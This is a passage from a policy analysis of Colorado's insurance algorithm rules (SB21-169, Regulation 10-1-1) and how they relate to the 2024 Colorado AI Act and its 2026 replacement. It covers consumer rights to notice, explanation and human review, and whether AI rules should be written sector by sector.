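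It is unclear whether the attorney general had adopted final rules by early December. As of 20 November, the Act's start date was still 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### What is an insurance customer owed?

The legislature did give the insurance commissioner a way to help the driver. The 2026 Act adds a paragraph to SB21-169, section 10-3-1104.9(3)(e), that lets the commissioner make rules on the notices and disclosures insurers give consumers. The paragraph took effect when the governor signed the Act. It is not limited to particular types of insurance, so the commissioner's rules could also cover homeowners' insurers.

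But the commissioner can choose whether to make these rules, whereas the attorney general must make rules for everyone else. It is unclear whether the commissioner has begun to use this power. The Division dropped a proposal for clearer explanations from Regulation 10-1-1 in 2025, which is not encouraging. The new paragraph also doesn't cover correction or human review, so the commissioner would need some other authority to require those.

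Without new rules, the driver will have to rely on the auto insurer's complaints process under Regulation 10-1-1 and on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a credit report raised the premium, the federal law requires the insurer to say so and name the agency that supplied the report, and the driver can dispute errors with that agency. The federal law generally does not help with braking data that the insurer collects through its own app. Neither the regulation nor the federal law entitles the driver to have a human reconsider the premium.

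Federal law lets members of most health plans appeal a denied claim and eventually take it to an independent reviewer. Homeowners do not even have the complaints process. Unlike the driver, a title insurer's customer is entitled to an explanation.

The exemption is harder to defend than it was in 2024, because the 2026 Act does not require risk programmes or assessments that insurers would have to duplicate. For an insurer's own decisions about customers, the exemption now mainly removes requirements for notices, explanations, correction and human review. There is still a case for letting the commissioner design notices that suit insurance and fit with federal notices, but it depends on the commissioner writing them.

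## How far did the insurance rules serve as a model for the general AI law?

The insurance rules probably had little influence on the general law. SB21-169 came almost three years before the 2024 AI Act, but the Act's text follows a Connecticut bill. The insurance rules seem to have mattered mainly as a reason to exempt insurers.

SB21-169, which covers insurers' algorithms, became law in 2021, before the Colorado AI Act. When Governor Polis signed the Act in 2024, he wrote that Colorado was "among the first in the country" to try to regulate AI on such a scale, according to Health Law Advisor.

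However, legislators had little experience under SB21-169 to learn from. When Polis signed the Act, Regulation 10-1-1 had been in force for six months and applied only to life insurers, whose first progress reports were not due for another two weeks. Legislators could have learned from the Division's consultations over the rule, but it was too early to tell how well the rule worked.

### The Connecticut bill

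In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum (a think tank), Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) found that Colorado's bill "closely follows the framework established in Connecticut Senate Bill 2", which Senator Maroney sponsored.

The wording of the two bills supports this. The 23 April version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) list the same seven items for an impact assessment in the same order. Both start most duties on 1 July 2025 and give companies 60 days to fix violations during the first year. Both also contain the same parts on general-purpose AI models and on labelling AI-generated content, which Colorado dropped before passing its bill.

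The list of protected grounds in particular suggests that the 2024 Act was not based on SB21-169. The Act names the same grounds as Connecticut's bill, including limited proficiency in English and veteran status. SB21-169 names sexual orientation, gender identity and gender expression, but the Act covers these only through a catch-all for other grounds that state or federal law protects. Drafters who had started from SB21-169 would probably have kept those three grounds in the list.

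The 2024 Act also omits other unusual features of SB21-169. It has no counterpart to ECDIS, to the comparison between a group's outcomes and its insurance losses, or to the officer's signed attestation. Both regimes include written risk programmes and continuing monitoring, but these are common in risk management, and the Act refers companies to the federal NIST framework for them. The Act mentions SB21-169 only in the clause that exempts insurers.

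Some lawyers and consultants give the Act other origins. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces it to the European Union's approach of regulating AI by level of risk. KPMG's *AI Regulation* (2024) points to both NIST and the EU, and mentions the Division's rule only as another example of Colorado's activity on AI. Both accounts are compatible with the Connecticut one, since Connecticut's drafters could have used the same sources.

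It is unclear whether the sponsors, the governor, the attorney general, the commissioner or the state's AI task force publicly called SB21-169 a model for the AI Act. Such a statement would be some evidence that the insurance law encouraged legislators to act, but it would not change where the Act's wording came from.

### How Connecticut treated insurers

Connecticut's bill gave the state's insurance commissioner a small role. The commissioner could designate a risk framework that insurers could use instead of NIST's as the basis for their risk programmes. Following that framework could also help an insurer defend itself if it found and fixed a violation. But insurers still had to complete impact assessments and give customers notices, and the attorney general could enforce those requirements.

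Colorado's bill as introduced gave its own commissioner no such role, which is surprising because Colorado had much more insurance regulation to build on than Connecticut. Connecticut had relied on a bulletin, issued under existing statutes, that largely adopted a national model for insurers' use of AI (Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera, 2024, *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*). The omission suggests that Colorado's drafters were not thinking much about SB21-169.

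Colorado's enacted clause exempted insurers from the whole Act, going much further than Connecticut's provision. Connecticut's Senate adopted two amendments when it passed its bill on 24 April, according to Plural Policy's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These could have added a broader exemption that Colorado then borrowed. The bill stalled in Connecticut's House after the governor's office hinted at a veto, according to Connecticut Public (2024).

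### The three regimes compared

| | Insurance rules | 2024 AI Act | 2026 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of harm | Worse outcomes for a protected group than a reasonable correlation to the insurance practice justifies | Unlawful differential treatment or impact from using AI | None of its own; existing discrimination law applies |
| Governance programme | Required for life, auto and health insurers that use ECDIS | Required for deployers, except some small ones | None |
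| Testing or impact assessment | Testing required, but no rule says how | Impact assessment at least yearly, with no set test | None |
| Consumer notice and review | Complaints process | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal | Notice, explanation, correction and some human review |
| Regulator | Insurance commissioner | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Pace of introduction | A few types of insurance at a time, from 2023 | One date for every sector | One date for every sector |

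The legislature could have learned the most from the insurance regime's experience with testing. The Division published a draft test for life insurers in September 2023 and still has no final one. The 2024 Act avoided this problem by letting deployers choose how to measure bias. Rice and colleagues contrast this with New York City's Local Law 144, which prescribes audits and drew criticism for relying on undeveloped standards or the wrong metrics. Civil society groups, however, worried that the Colorado Act would give companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

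Both worries are reasonable. A bad test can make a fair model look discriminatory or hide real discrimination, but a company that chooses its own test can choose one it expects to pass. There is no clear evidence that the Division's difficulties influenced the legislature's choice.

### One type of insurance at a time

The Division introduced its rules gradually because SB21-169 required it to consult first and to write rules by type of insurance. Life, auto and health insurers did not all have a working governance rule until almost five years after the statute took effect.

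The 2024 Act gave lenders, landlords, employers, hospitals and everyone else it covered the same start date, about 20 months after the governor signed it. The attorney general could write rules to explain the duties but did not have to, and the Act required no special consultation.

The slower approach let the Division improve its rule before extending it. Life insurers originally had to rank their risks with a "rubric", but the amended rule lets insurers use documented policies and procedures instead, according to Faegre Drinker. The slower approach also gave insurers more chances to argue for weaker rules. An earlier draft would have made them evaluate their data for statistical bias and for how well it represented the population. The Division dropped this requirement, though it is unclear whether it did so because insurers objected.

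A single start date gives every affected industry a reason to ask for a delay at the same time, and the legislature did postpone the 2024 Act. A staggered schedule might have saved parts of the Act but would not have addressed the governor's objection to regulating results regardless of intent.

### What the repeal did to insurers' position

In 2024 the exemption spared insurers from a law stricter than their own rules in most respects. The 2026 Act made the general law less strict than the insurance rules on governance. It dropped duties that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counts among the old Act's most burdensome. Seven weeks after the governor signed the 2026 Act, auto and health insurers had to have complete governance frameworks under Regulation 10-1-1.

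Suppose a lender buys the same credit and shopping data as the auto insurer and uses it to decide who gets a loan. The insurer must have board oversight, keep an inventory of its models, conduct a yearly review and send the Division a signed report. The 2026 Act requires none of this from the lender. But a borrower rejected because of the lender's model is entitled to an explanation and can ask for a human review. The insurer's customer has neither right under the Act.

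The gap in governance may be smaller in practice. Goodwin expects many companies to keep some governance because the 2026 Act's liability rules give them a reason to show they took care. This is plausible for a large lender, which would want good records if a borrower sued, but a landlord with ten flats is unlikely to set up a governance programme that the Act doesn't require. Goodwin also notes that other laws, such as the Colorado Privacy Act, may still require a risk assessment.

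When legislators passed the repeal, they probably treated insurance as a separate subject and did not weigh the two regimes against each other. If they had considered the Division's governance rule a success worth copying, it would have been odd to remove similar duties from everyone else just before the rule reached auto and health insurers. They also could have repealed the rule if they had considered it a failure.

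### Did the 2026 Act borrow the Division's method?

Parts of the 2026 Act resemble the Division's approach. The Colorado General Assembly finds in the Act that explanations of adverse decisions may need to differ between sectors, and calls for rules that account for "sector-specific practices". When writing rules, the attorney general may include guidance for particular sectors and must engage consumer advocates, developers, deployers and sector regulators, take written comments and hold at least one public hearing. The 2024 Act contained no such requirements.

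Most of the resemblance to the insurance rules looks like coincidence. Federal law already requires lenders, schools and hospitals to give people notices, and the 2026 Act has separate provisions for each. The legislature could easily have chosen sector-specific guidance to avoid duplicate notices, without considering SB21-169. Public comments and hearings are also a normal part of rulemaking. Goodwin compares the new consumer rights to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, not to Colorado's insurance rules.

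The 2026 Act also leaves out the most distinctive part of the Division's method, the requirement that the commissioner write rules by type of insurance. Under the Act, the attorney general may issue sector guidance but doesn't have to, and every sector has the same start date.

Legislators evidently had the insurance rules in mind when they gave the commissioner new power over insurers' notices, which is the one clear case of deliberate influence. But they used those rules to deal with insurers rather than as a model for other industries.

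### Should each sector have its own rules?

The legislature's finding about explanations supports regulating sector by sector, because one rule for several sectors may be too general to help people in any of them. A driver with a high premium needs to know which data raised it, while a rejected job applicant may need to know which qualification the software failed to recognize.

Expertise is another reason, and the attorney general has few resources to develop it. The 2026 Act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Even with the department's existing staff, that is very little for a law that covers lending, hiring, housing, education, health care and public benefits.

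A general law can use sector regulators without exempting the companies they regulate. Colorado's attorney general must already consult these regulators. Connecticut's bill went further and would have let the state's insurance commissioner shape insurers' risk programmes, while insurers' customers kept the right to a notice.

Advocates of a general law worry most about the gaps between sectors. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the 2026 Act exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated systems for important decisions. Sectoral rules protect people only where a regulator has the power to write them and has done so. The Division has not written any for homeowners' insurance, and landlords generally have no equivalent of the insurance commissioner.

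Goodwin notes that the 2024 Act's scope was unclear because it covered lending and health-care decisions but exempted many of the companies that make them.

The main reply is that a general law tends to rely on vague standards, such as "reasonable care", and to attract opposition from every industry it covers. Colorado's experience gives this some support, since the 2024 Act never took effect in practice and the Division's narrower rule did. But the Division hasn't settled how to test for discrimination either, which is the hardest technical question.

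The stronger case is for a general law that guarantees basic rights to notice, explanation and human review, combined with technical rules from sector regulators where they have the expertise. Colorado now has most of these parts. The main obstacle in insurance is the exemption from those basic rights.
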